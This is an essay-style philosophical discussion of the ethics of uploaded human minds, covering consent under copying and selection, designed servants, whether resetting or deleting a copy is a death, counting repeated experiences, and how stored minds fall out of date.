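### Giving her somewhere else to go

Chomanski doesn't conclude that creating emulations is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The embryo would otherwise never develop. In exchange, Balthasar must hold a remote control that can alter the child's personality or kill the child at any time in its life. He could accept if everyone in his world always acted justly, but should refuse if everyone were cruel. Real people are mostly somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from misusing the remote control.

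Chomanski doubts that a single official body could do this. A licensing office for creators of uploads might come under the influence of the firms that want licences. He cites studies in which compulsory reporting and official investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and he notes that nobody has a good way to measure whether research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Sandberg had suggested giving uploads legal ownership of the hardware they run on, but Chomanski replies that the officials who enforce this would be as imperfect as the operators.

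Chomanski's alternative, which he presents as an outline, relies on competition. An upload with an income could hire an agency to protect her and change agencies if it served her badly. The agencies would watch for mistreated uploads, since each one is a possible customer. Uploads could also choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

The obvious difficulty is that uploads may have little or no money to pay an agency. A lawyer in the earlier example kept $1,000 a year after paying for her hardware, so an agency that charged $200 would take a fifth of it. An enslaved upload earns nothing, may never have heard of the agencies, and can't call one. Chomanski suggests that agencies would find secret laboratories by monitoring electricity use, for example, but they would be searching for people who can't yet pay them.

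Copying causes a more serious problem. Competition protects tenants because a landlord loses the rent when they leave. But if the surgeon transfers to another company on Friday, her old operator can start Thursday's snapshot on Saturday, and that instance won't know that anyone has left. Her departure protects only her. To protect the others, somebody would have to stop operators from keeping and running old files, including files of people who never hired an agency. That looks like work for a common authority, although Chomanski has good reason to want somebody watching that authority.

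### How volunteers take over

Suppose that these protections worked and every upload could safely refuse to be copied for work. The volunteers would still soon outnumber everyone else, as they did when one lawyer in a thousand agreed to be copied. Let p be the share of uploads who agree at the start, and suppose that each willing upload becomes k uploads in every round while the others don't copy themselves. After n rounds, the willing share is

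p · kⁿ / (p · kⁿ + 1 − p)

If one upload in a thousand is willing and the willing ones double each round, this happens:

| Rounds | Willing | Unwilling | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 999 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 999 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 999 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 99.9% |

Nobody has changed her mind, and all 999 refusers are still there. A survey would nevertheless find almost universal consent.

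Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies this kind of selection to a much larger sacrifice. His superorganism is a group of related emulations, each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. For each short job, the group runs a copy of a member, saved when she was working best, and deletes it afterwards, much like one of Hanson's spurs. Shulman thinks this could increase output several-fold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also train copies in different ways and keep only the best, as Hanson's firms do, but it would delete the others.

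These methods would also put pressure on everybody else. Suppose a year of computing costs $20,000. An ordinary lawyer who drafts 1,000 contracts in that time has to charge at least $20 each. A superorganism drafts 2,000 on the same computer and can charge $10. At that price, the ordinary lawyer earns half of what her hardware costs, so although she is free to refuse the superorganism's way of life, she can't afford to keep running if she does.

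A country could ban such groups, but Shulman expects that rivals that allowed them would gain economically and militarily. He imagines two nations that could each destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of their own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would dread that loss, but a superorganism could treat it as a larger version of its daily deletions and replace its members afterwards.

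Members might accept deletion for different reasons. Some may believe they survive in their copies. Others may care more about a cause than about their own survival, like a soldier who would die for her country and would do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her commitments. The group could strengthen these attitudes. Even an upload who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about each other, because a quarrel between them would hurt someone she cares about.

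The near-unanimous consent in the table is poor evidence that the work is good for the uploaded workers, because selection would produce the same consent even if the job were miserable. The contentment of Hanson's ems is poor evidence for the same reason.

Consent also gives permission, though, and it can do so however rare the first volunteer was. Few people would agree to defuse bombs, but the consent of those who do is still valid. If the one willing upload understood the work, could turn it down, and made copies who could each quit, the employer would have her permission and theirs. A copy's permission can't rest only on what her ancestor said, for the same reasons that apply to the surgeon's contract.

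Shulman's groups fail this test because they delete each member before she could have second thoughts, as a human volunteer might after a month. They then start another copy of her from the moment when she was most committed. Members agree to deletion after a limited time partly so that their values don't have time to change.

Operators could select answers from a single person too. Suppose the surgeon agrees to a bad contract only one time in 200 that she is woken, when she is in a reckless mood and the operator phrases it well. If he resets her and varies the conditions, he has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one yes in 1,000 attempts. He can then save and copy that instance, and every copy will sincerely remember agreeing but will have no memory of the other 999 conversations. This seems much worse than finding a rare volunteer, because the surgeon has usually said no and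 the operator has treated each no as a reason to ask again.

### People made to serve

Some agreements may not be valid even if nobody was pressured into them. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to end it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would allow the sale. But Nozick was discussing people who sell their own freedom, and an original who sells her copies gives up somebody else's, unless the copies are still her. Even his position therefore doesn't clearly cover the surgeon.

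Steve Petersen, a philosopher who defends robot servants, imagines a machine called the Person-o-matic that makes artificial people to order. He argues that it would be permissible to order one who wants above all else to serve. Nobody has taken anything from her, because she never wanted anything different. She also wouldn't have existed if her makers hadn't wanted a servant. Breeders gave labradors a love of fetching partly because it was useful to hunters, and few people think this wronged the dogs.

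Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply with the example of a conscious space probe whose makers designed it to long for a fatal dive into the Sun. It sends back its data in ecstasy and believes that it chose the mission freely. They object most strongly when such a being would die for something trivial, because it then fails to see that its life matters as much as its makers' lives. They also think designers should leave an artificial person able to examine its values and change them. Their objection to trivial deaths applies to a member of one of Shulman's groups who accepts deletion after drafting a standard lease, unless she is right that she survives in the other members.

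In an earlier article, *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), Chomanski argued that the wrong lies in the designer's character. He granted that the servants might benefit and might even count as autonomous on some definitions, but he held that someone who builds a person to be obedient inevitably shows the vice of manipulativeness.

Bales grants Petersen's side almost every favorable assumption. The servants he imagines enjoy their work, never do anything immoral on the job, could leave at any moment, and have had the same wishes since they came into existence. He still thinks that making them impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. One reason is that all their wishes depend on somebody else's. The servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and she would stop wanting to if the human stopped caring about floors. Bales compares her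 with a wife, imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he wants. Chomanski thinks this wife's problem is obsessiveness, but Bales thinks it is servility, and that the servant is more servile, since even the wife has some wishes of her own.

His other reason is that, although everyone's desires have causes, the servant's makers chose hers to suit themselves. Labradors don't trouble Bales, because they have many desires that no human ordered and often want to go on fetching long after their owners have had enough. He also rejects the idea that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. For example, a husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier can wrong her even if she is no worse off.

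Bales's argument assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and partly on how her desires arose, and he says both assumptions are controversial. Someone who thinks only her present state of mind matters will see a contented person doing what she wants. Petersen and Bales both end by admitting they may be wrong.

### When the servant used to be free

Most of this debate concerns people designed from scratch. Bales leaves out brainwashing that replaces earlier desires, but an operator who edits an upload would be doing that. A case he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele is a better guide. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious and is thriving in her own way, until a dean hypnotises her so that she thinks and works like Ann. Beth now has much the same motives as Ann, but she has them because the dean replaced her own. An operator who makes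 a reluctant surgeon love night shifts has treated her as the dean treated Beth.

The surgeon's history also weakens Petersen's defence. His made-to-order servant could not have existed with different wishes, but the surgeon's copy could have, because she had different wishes before the edit. If the operator replies that he would never have started a copy who refused to work, he is only describing his plans, and Kavka's couple could say the same about their child.

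On the other hand, Bales's complaint about borrowed desires doesn't apply well to most uploads. If engineers can make only small changes, as Hanson assumes, a surgeon who loves her job will still have her friends, her taste in music and her opinions about the hospital. Bales accepts that a servant might keep her autonomy if she has a wide range of desires, many of them ones she formed herself or could give up. But those other desires also give the surgeon more to lose than a servant who wants only to serve, because she can miss people such as her children.

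Bradley and Saad's Emma shows how unpleasant the changes themselves could be. Her makers attach stress, anxiety or fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops thinking them. When she begins to believe that humans shouldn't dominate minds like hers, they delete the belief. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that she remains obedient, and give her an aversion to thinking about her own values. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, which pass in just under two years of real time.

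The company might try to make up for the suffering with pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's answer that you can't excuse punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Also, many early Emmas suffer and are deleted before they feel any pleasure, and treating a later Emma well does nothing for them.

Emma is an extreme case, and Bradley and Saad don't offer her as a forecast. Because her makers average the brains of thousands of volunteers, she starts out barely coherent and needs vast amounts of correction. A faithful copy of one surgeon would start with a working mind and values formed over a lifetime. The copy's operator could skip most of Emma's training, but he would still be tempted to lie to the copy and edit out her objections.

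This difference also helps with what Bradley and Saad call the start-up problem. Engineers can't get Emma's consent to the process that shapes her wishes, because she has no settled wishes when it begins. The surgeon already has settled wishes, so before an operator removes her boredom, he can start the unedited snapshot, explain the change and ask whether she agrees to it. She might welcome it, as people welcome a drug that helps them concentrate, or she might say that boredom is how she notices when a job is bad for her. If she refuses, the edited copy's enthusiasm doesn't cancel the refusal. Because an operator could reset her and keep asking until she agrees, someone independent would have to ask her and record her first answer where the operator couldn't delete it.

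## Is resetting or deleting a copy a death?

An uploaded worker could agree to everything else about a job and still object to how it ends. Suppose an accountant called Ruth is scanned at nine one morning. The scan doesn't harm her, and she goes off to visit clients. Her employer starts a copy from the scan, and the copy spends the day on tax returns. At about three, the copy decides to apologise to Ruth's brother, whom Ruth hasn't spoken to since Christmas. At five the operator deletes the copy. Ruth hasn't made the same decision, so she doesn't ring her brother that evening.

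If Ruth is forty, she and the copy shared about 350,000 hours of life before spending eight hours apart. Whether anyone died at five o'clock depends on how much those eight hours matter, and on whether it matters who lived them.

### The case for calling it forgetting

Hanson's ems would regard resetting or deleting a copy as choosing not to remember a day. Scott Alexander explains in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* that, to an em with a thousand other copies, going to sleep and not waking up would feel like handing over to another version of itself. He also points readers to Hanson's essay "Is Forgotten Party Death?"

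People lose whole evenings to drink, and doctors give sedatives under which patients talk and answer questions but remember nothing afterwards. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had taken a sleeping pill with a similar effect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he explains that the pill leaves him awake for an hour, but by morning he has forgotten the second half of it. Nobody thinks he died whenever he took the pill. If he solves a problem in that second half hour, he has to write himself a letter about it, as though to someone else. The copy could have left Ruth a note about her brother in the same way.

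A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias starts with a drug that would perfectly erase the copy's day and return her to her nine o'clock state. Deleting her and starting the nine o'clock snapshot would have exactly the same result, as would starting a second instance from that snapshot and then quickly deleting the first. The reader asks at what point in this series forgetting becomes killing, and why.

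AgentME, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining that the operator merges the copy back into Ruth at five. Ruth would then remember both days, as people do in *Kiln People*, and the copy would have nothing to fear. Now suppose the operator first resets the copy's memory to nine o'clock, which is much like a drunken blackout. Ruth already has every memory the copy has left, so merging them adds nothing, and deleting the copy seems to have the same result. The weak step is the reset, because it erases the day in dispute before the merger could save it.

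### Somebody at five o'clock

Just before five, the copy at work is somebody who will have no further experiences. During the half-hour that Parfit would later forget, he could still look forward to eating breakfast, but if the copy looks forward to dinner, only Ruth will eat it. A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that somebody could shoot one copy without the other noticing.

"Forgetting" is also an odd word for what happens to Ruth, who never spent the day on tax returns and so has nothing to forget. Theodore Sider discusses a related case in *Asymmetric Personal Identity*. Mitty is a frustrated suburbanite by day and fights crime by night. At night he remembers everything, but by day he doesn't know his night-time self exists. Sider judges that the night-time Mitty was the daytime one, but that the daytime Mitty will not be the night-time one. He grants that one-way identity might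 seem logically absurd. If something similar is true of Ruth, the copy was Ruth at breakfast, but Ruth at breakfast was never going to be the copy. In that case, deleting the copy ends the only person who lived through the day of tax returns.

The copy might also object. Another reader suggested asking her, and suspected that anyone who won't take ten seconds to ask is afraid she will say no. Eight hours could be long enough to change her answer. She might have a religious conversion, or notice that Ruth and the employer both want her gone and start to see Ruth as an enemy.

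Even if Hanson is right that ems will believe nobody dies, the belief could be wrong. As Alexander observes, competition would favour it whether or not it is true. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, complains that Hanson claims to set aside questions such as "Is it me?" while tacitly assuming that ems are as human as anyone else. If they are, so is the copy at five o'clock, and Hanson can't dismiss her objection as a software fault.

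### How much of the copy is left in Ruth?

Parfit's theory is the best support for the forgetting view. He counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping an earlier belief. Connectedness is strong if at least half the usual number of these connections hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty can be continuous with herself as a girl even if she has forgotten most of her childhood.

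Parfit calls connectedness and continuity together Relation R, and thinks any cause can produce it, including a scanner. Being the same person also requires that nobody else has the same relation to the earlier person. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of course notes on Parfit, explains that identity is all or nothing, while Relation R comes in degrees and weakens over time.

To separate identity from what matters in survival, Parfit imagines a scanner that sends his blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica of him. The scanner also damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live. The replica isn't Parfit, since both exist at once, but it will love his family and finish his book. Parfit concludes that dying while this replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, and that identity is therefore not what matters. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position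 in *What counts as death*, on his blog Cold Takes. In one sense he would regard all of his copies as himself, because he would care about them as he cares about his future selves. In another sense he would regard none of them as himself, because he doesn't think he is his future selves either.

For an hour-old copy, Ruth is like the replica on Mars. She has almost all of the copy's memories, habits and intentions, and she will go on living with them. Hanson told Fitch that a new copy stays recognisably like its source until experience has had time to change its personality and moods. Suppose that Ruth and the copy each lose 2% a year of what they shared at nine o'clock, and that they lose different parts of it at random.

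| Time since copying | The copy still has | Both still have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | nearly everything | nearly everything |
| 1 year | 98% | 96% |
| 30 years | 55% | 30% |

After thirty years, Ruth and the copy share less than a third of what they had in common at the start. Ruth has none of the copy's memories of those years, which might include a marriage and a second career. Deleting the copy then destroys much of what Parfit thinks matters in survival, even if Ruth is healthy. Hanson leaves open whether ems would lose their shared identity gradually or at some particular point as copies grew apart.

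### If every instance is a separate person

Many people reject Parfit's conclusion because they care about the particular stream of experience they are having now. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, an essay on a discussion forum, imagines somebody who backs up her brain, goes rafting on lava and dies in an accident. The essay questions whether the backup does anything for the person who dies. On this view, each running instance is a separate subject, and deleting a copy kills that subject whether it has run for an hour, a year or thirty years.

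People who think resetting a copy is a death have to explain what makes it the same copy from minute to minute. An operator might move a copy to another computer while the copy is halfway through a tax return. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a mind can survive such a move. If they are wrong, the move killed the copy, even though she noticed nothing and finished the return. If they are right, a copy can survive a change of hardware, and it becomes harder to say why restarting her from a file saved one second earlier would be a death.

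### What the copy had to lose

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan measures the loss from the victim's side. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that the badness of a death depends on the good life the victim misses and on how strong her ties are, when she dies, to the self who would have lived it. He calls what she has at stake her time-relative interest in going on. A simplified version is

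harm = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + v₃s₃ + …

Here v is how good each future year would be for her, and s, between 0 and 1, is how strongly she is tied now to herself in that year. McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her a long and happy life but wipe out her memories and radically change her personality. He thinks she could reasonably refuse it, because her ties to the woman who would enjoy that life are so weak.

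He also concludes, controversially, that a newborn loses less by dying than an adult does. In an invented example where each good year is worth 1, a newborn with 80 years ahead and ties of 0.1 loses 8 (80 × 0.1), while a 40-year-old woman with 40 years ahead and ties of 0.7 loses 28 (40 × 0.7).

An hour-old copy has Ruth's memories, plans and attachments, so unlike a newborn, she has ties to her own future as strong as Ruth's. If she could have run for another forty years, she also loses 28. The one-year-old and thirty-year-old copies lose about as much for each year they could have had. McMahan thinks these ties depend on the same brain continuing to work, so he would probably not count Ruth's evening as part of the copy's future.

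An employer could try to use the formula as an excuse, arguing that the copy had no future to lose because he had rented her computer only until five, even though he chose the length of the rental. He could also edit her to care about nothing beyond the day's tax returns, which would weaken her ties to the future. McMahan can reply that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her, rather than because it harms her, and that this wrong is no less serious when she has less to lose.

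If Ruth is still alive, deleting the copy means the following.

| View | One hour old | One year old | Thirty years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | a lost hour | a lost year, like severe amnesia | too much to call forgetting |
| Parfit | about as good as survival | most of what matters survives in Ruth | much of what matters is gone |
| Separate subjects | a death | a death | a death |
| McMahan | a great loss, if she could have gone on | a great loss, if she could have gone on | a great loss, if she could have gone on |

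The disagreement is widest over the hour-old copy, which is the kind that Hanson's employers would use most.

### Pausing, storing, resetting and erasing

Instead of deleting the copy at five, the operator could pause her and set a date to restart her, such as Monday. Bostrom and Shulman compare waking as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and a pause is even easier to survive, since the copy continues from exactly where she stopped. A long pause could harm her greatly, because her friends would grow old in the meantime, but it wouldn't be a death on any of these views.

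The operator could also store her without setting a restart date. Suppose he stores two such copies on the same evening. Somebody restarts one sixty years later, but the other's disk fails and it never wakes again. The first copy was only paused, though the two files did not differ when he stored them. Whether storing her amounted to killing her therefore depends on what other people do afterwards. Leaving the date open also makes it easy for the operator to avoid the question, since he can promise to restart her some day and never do it.

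How much the copy loses in a reset depends on which snapshot the operator uses. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. If the operator goes back to the version from 4:55, the copy loses five minutes and still intends to apologise to her brother. If he goes back to nine o'clock, she loses the whole day. In the short story "Lena", the operators go back to a snapshot from 2031 every time. Someone who thinks each instance is a separate subject will see every reset as a death and a birth, however recent the snapshot.

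Erasing the last copy is different because no version of the person remains. Suppose Ruth has died and the operator destroys the only remaining file of her mind. Even Hanson's comparison to forgetting no longer fits, because nobody is left to forget. Parfit would find no future person with Relation R to Ruth, and on McMahan's account the copy loses all the years she could have had. One reader on Overcoming Bias compared deleting a spare copy to pruning a tree, and thought it became murder only when the whole tree was gone. Erasing the last file is also the only one of the four acts that is certain to be irreversible. An operator who has stored a copy can still restart her if he decides he was wrong about identity.

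The exception is again the view that each instance is a separate subject. On that view, the last copy loses no more than any other copy would, although Ruth's family loses more. Erasing a snapshot that nobody has ever started might not kill anyone.

Operators could avoid most erasures by keeping the files. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state of each instance when it ends, and they suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the budget on storage. At the invented price of $1 per subjective hour, that would be less than a cent for the copy's eight-hour day. If full storage costs too much, they recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct the final state exactly. For the copy, that means the nine o'clock snapshot and a record of everything she saw and heard. But an operator can reconstruct her from that record only by running her through Tuesday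 again, so she would have to relive the day even if it was a bad one.

### A thousand Tuesdays

Suppose the copy has a two-hour migraine that Tuesday, and the employer has her work the day a thousand times, resetting her to nine o'clock and giving her the same returns each time. Bostrom and Shulman list extra copies and repetitions as separate ways to increase the amount of conscious experience. They hold that, other things being equal, two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. By that measure, the thousand Tuesdays contain 2,000 hours of migraine, the same total as if a thousand copies had each worked one Tuesday side by side.

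Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends this way of counting. If two identical brains had only one experience between them, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against making the copy. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain already exists somewhere. On the single-experience view, nobody could then cause any new pain, which he finds absurd.

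The philosopher Arnold Zuboff disagrees. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals, while somebody swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without having crossed the table at any particular moment. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience continued throughout, whichever brain we decide was yours.

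Bostrom's argument also applies to an employer who runs the copy on two computers in step, in case one fails. He imagines turning one computer into two by splitting every wire along its length. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire doesn't change the number of experiences, and neither does moving apart two halves that already have insulation between them. One experience must therefore become two when the insulation goes in, because each half can then respond to different signals. By this test, running the copy on a backup computer creates a second experience of the migraine.

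Bostrom distinguishes the number of experiences from the number of people who have them. The thousand Tuesdays harm one person a thousand times if a reset only makes that person forget, or a thousand people once each if every instance is a separate subject. Parfit would say that once we know how all the experiences are connected, there is no further fact for the two sides to disagree about.

Many people would think it worse for one person to have a thousand migraines than for a thousand people to have one each, because the pain would wear her down and she would come to dread it. Resetting a copy between migraines removes that difference, since each one feels to her like the first in weeks. But if a flickering light in her virtual office is causing them, she never finds out, so she never asks anyone to fix it.

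Whether the copies are separate people matters more when the employer wants to compensate them for the work. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review describes a firm that gives one em a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays. If deletion only makes one continuing person forget a day's work, this may be a generous arrangement. If the copies are separate people, each remembers the holidays but lives for only one day and spends all of it working.

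The possible number of deaths varies much more than the amount of pain. If Bostrom is right, a thousand Tuesdays contain 2,000 hours of migraine no matter who experiences it, but they might contain a thousand deaths or none. An inspector could order the employer to fix the light without first deciding how many deaths there were.

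## Why does a digital mind fall out of date, and how fast?

Jonathan Swift, in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), describes a country where a few people, the Struldbruggs, never die but go on ageing. The language there is "always upon the flux", and after two hundred years a Struldbrugg can exchange only a few general words with his mortal neighbours. He can't catch up by reading, because he forgets the beginning of a sentence before he reaches the end. Anyone who wants to know his age asks which kings he remembers and looks up their dates. Struldbruggs can't name any king who came to the throne after they turned eighty.

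An upload could fall behind in three ways. A snapshot in storage learns nothing while society changes. An upload that keeps running does learn, but it may become less able to learn as its experience builds up. An upload run very slowly may still have a flexible mind, but experience too little time in each calendar year to keep up.

The remedies differ too. An operator who restarts from an old snapshot gets back a younger and more flexible mind, but one that knows nothing about events since the scan.

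### What a stored mind misses

In "Lena", context drift affects MMAcevedo's understanding of society first and his language later. Researchers have measured how fast both kinds of knowledge change.

Few adults had more reason to keep their accent than Queen Elizabeth II, but hers changed between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Monophthongal vowel changes in Received Pronunciation*, by Harrington, Palethorpe and Watson, analysed nine of her annual Christmas broadcasts from that period. It measured resonances of the vocal tract, which shift as a speaker moves her jaw and tongue. Ten of the eleven vowels compared moved significantly. On average, the vowels ended up between the Queen's old ones and those of women who broadcast for the BBC in the 1980s. Harrington told Cosmos that in 1952 she would have pronounced "that man in the black hat" as "thet men in the bleck het".

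A snapshot of her from 1952 would still have said "bleck het" in 1985. Listeners would have understood it easily but noticed that it sounded old.

Words change more slowly than accents. In an Open University recording, the biologist Mark Pagel notes that "bird" is *vogel* in German, *pájaro* in Spanish and *uccello* in Italian, and was *avis* in Caesar's Latin, while other basic words have barely changed. His colleague Quentin Atkinson defines a word's half-life as the time after which there is a 50% chance that a different word has replaced it. He puts the shortest half-lives at about 400 to 500 years. The chance of losing a word within t years is

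1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. MMAcevedo's scan dates from 2031, and his English is slightly old-fashioned by 2075. Over those 44 years, the chance is 6% to 7% for the fastest-changing words. The team's 2007 paper gives a shortest half-life of about 750 years, which lowers it to 4%.

Pagel and his colleagues also argued that people replace rare words sooner than common ones. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* tested this on more than a thousand pairs of Latin and Spanish words and a similar number from ancient and modern Greek. It found only a weak link between how often a word is used and whether it is replaced, so an operator couldn't count on words to last just because they are common.

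Grammar seems to change about as slowly. A study described in Discover followed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English and found that 98 are still irregular more than a thousand years later. At that pace, two or three of the 98 would become regular in 44 years, and an upload that used the old forms would sound quaint.

Job skills change much faster. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or been less than a twentieth as common. When they compared advertisements for the same occupation from the same employer in the same city, 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The figure was 47% for computing and mathematical jobs and under 20%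 for education and law.

The next table projects these rates over 44 years. It assumes that each twelve-year period affects the same share of the jobs not yet affected.

| What changes | Measured pace | Chance of change in 44 years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing job asks for a new skill | 47% in 12 years | about 90% |
| Average job asks for a new skill | 29% in 12 years | about 72% |
| Education or law job asks for a new skill | under 20% in 12 years | under 56% |
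| Another word replaces one of the fastest-changing basic words | 50% in 400–500 years | 6–7% |
| Irregular verb becomes regular | 45% in over 1,000 years | 2–3% |

The projected job figures are probably too high, because some jobs change repeatedly while others hardly change. Needing one new skill is also much less serious than being unable to do the job. But skills change so much faster than words that an upload's knowledge should fall out of date well before its language, as it does in "Lena".

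Some apparent language problems may also be gaps in knowledge. Deming and Noray list DevOps, a way of organising software teams, among the fastest-growing skills. A programmer scanned in 2007 would understand every word in "ask DevOps to fix it" except "DevOps", and so wouldn't know whom to ask. This could explain why people have to reword their instructions to MMAcevedo after only 44 years.

Deming and Noray's figures also suggest which stored workers would last longest. For each skill, they took the difference between the shares of advertisements that mentioned it in 2007 and 2019, then added up the differences for each occupation. Computing scores 4.8, schoolteaching 1.6 and driving 1.3, with an average of 3.0. The low score for driving fits "Lena", in which operators still use MMAcevedo as a driver. Deming and Noray warn that their method may miss changes in licensed professions, because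 a hospital doesn't need to advertise for a technique that every medical school now teaches. A surgeon's snapshot could therefore be badly out of date even though the advertisements for her job had hardly changed.

All these rates come from societies of people living at human speed. At a thousand times that speed, Swift's two hundred years would pass in 73 days, so uploads talking mostly to one another might soon be hard for anyone else to understand. But younger speakers lead most changes in a language, and Hanson expects em children to be rare, so pronunciation in a city full of middle-aged copies might change very slowly.

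### Learning against obsolescence

Living workers in a changing trade lose old skills and gain new ones. Deming and Noray mention research on Apple's announcement that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash, once a standard tool for animated web pages. Demand for Flash skills quickly disappeared. Programmers' pay did not suffer, because they soon learned other skills, but a stored programmer would still have known only Flash.

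Deming and Noray describe this race with a simple model. A worker's output after n years is proportional to

(H + n·a) · (1 − d)ⁿ

H is what she learned in school, a is what she adds each year on the job, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The same formula can describe an upload. Suppose H is 10 and a is 1 for a worker running at human speed. Then a is 0 for a stored mind and 0.001 for a mind running at a thousandth of human speed.

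| | After 10 years, 2% of tasks new each year | After 44 years, 2% new | After 44 years, 5% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Human speed, always learning | 16.3 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Human speed, stops learning after 10 years | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| A thousandth of human speed | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

In economic terms, a slow mind is little different from one in storage. Even a worker who never stops learning eventually becomes less productive. When 5% of tasks are new each year, her output peaks after about ten years, even though her ability to learn hasn't changed, because her stock of skills has grown so large that she loses more from it each year than she can add.

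Human careers show a similar pattern. Deming and Noray found that graduates in computing and engineering start with a large pay advantage that shrinks quickly as they gain experience, and that many leave for jobs that change less. The most able graduates leave soonest, because fast learners gain most in jobs where what they learn stays useful. But an employer who has made 50,000 copies of a programmer wants them to program, and may not let them become managers.

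### Does a mind stiffen with use?

Hanson thinks ems have to retire because brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* extends this hypothesis to software, product design, species and single cells. A system that has adapted closely to one setting becomes fragile and harder to adapt to another.

He explains this by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without affecting the rest, and architecture is everything else. For a contract lawyer, a new tax rate is content. The assumption that each signature belongs to one person is closer to architecture, because much of her knowledge of contracts depends on it. If clients start sending copies of themselves to sign, she has to rethink all of that knowledge. The more she has learned under the old assumption, the more she has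 to redo, so a beginner might learn the new law faster.

The computer scientist Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, disputes the comparison with software. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had grown to more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers can keep changing it because it is modular, so someone fixing the sound on a phone needs to look at only a few thousand lines. He thinks brains are partly modular too, since a stroke can take away a person's ability to read without harming their other abilities. If updates damaged software, the most heavily updated programs should age fastest, but Lemire believes the opposite.

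Hanson replies that systems such as Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem and nobody has to change it. When the problem changes enough, people start from scratch, and he thinks they do this far too often for youthful impatience to explain it. He was still defending the idea in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview. His reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because he can attribute a program's survival to an architecture that fitted the problem and its replacement to one that didn't. A fair test would require identifying the architecture in advance and predicting which changes would break it.

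In an Overcoming Bias post on decay, Hanson points to the shift with age from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. This is uncertain support for his view, because old people have old brains as well as long experience. Lemire lists lost neurons, inflammation and failing hormones, and notes that about a third of people who reach ninety suffer from dementia. An upload need not have these problems unless its makers reproduce them, as they seem to have done with MMAcevedo.

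Lemire also thinks that older people have less to gain from new skills when they can already make a living with the old ones. A reader of Overcoming Bias used a similar argument to explain why established scientists resist new theories, and saw no need to add "rot" to the explanation. In the reader's example, a physicist of fifty is somewhat less quick than he was at twenty, and nearly everything he has gained since is knowledge of the old theory, so he has good reason to defend it.

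An upload with decades of work ahead has more time to benefit from retraining, so this reason for refusing to learn might be weaker. The obsolescence in Deming and Noray's model would still affect it, but that isn't a fault in the mind either. Only the part of human decline that comes from experience itself supports Hanson's claim, and nobody has cleanly separated that part from the effects of aging, because nobody has had long experience in a young brain.

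The limited evidence suggests that any loss of flexibility is gradual. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels were still changing in her late fifties, though she didn't fully adopt the newer accent. In Deming and Noray's study of job advertisements, about 41% of those for technical jobs asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with twelve years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for people with four or more years' experience. Employers evidently expect experienced technical workers to have kept learning. These figures may exaggerate how adaptable such workers are, because those who couldn't keep up may already have left the field.

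Hanson expects experience to help for a long time. He puts most working ems at a subjective age of 50 or more, near the peak of their productivity. He told Klein that an em could work for perhaps a subjective century before having to stop, but his summary of *The Age of Em* gives a few centuries. At a thousand times human speed, three centuries take about 110 days. Hanson later called the longer figure a guess, and no human career is long enough to check either figure.

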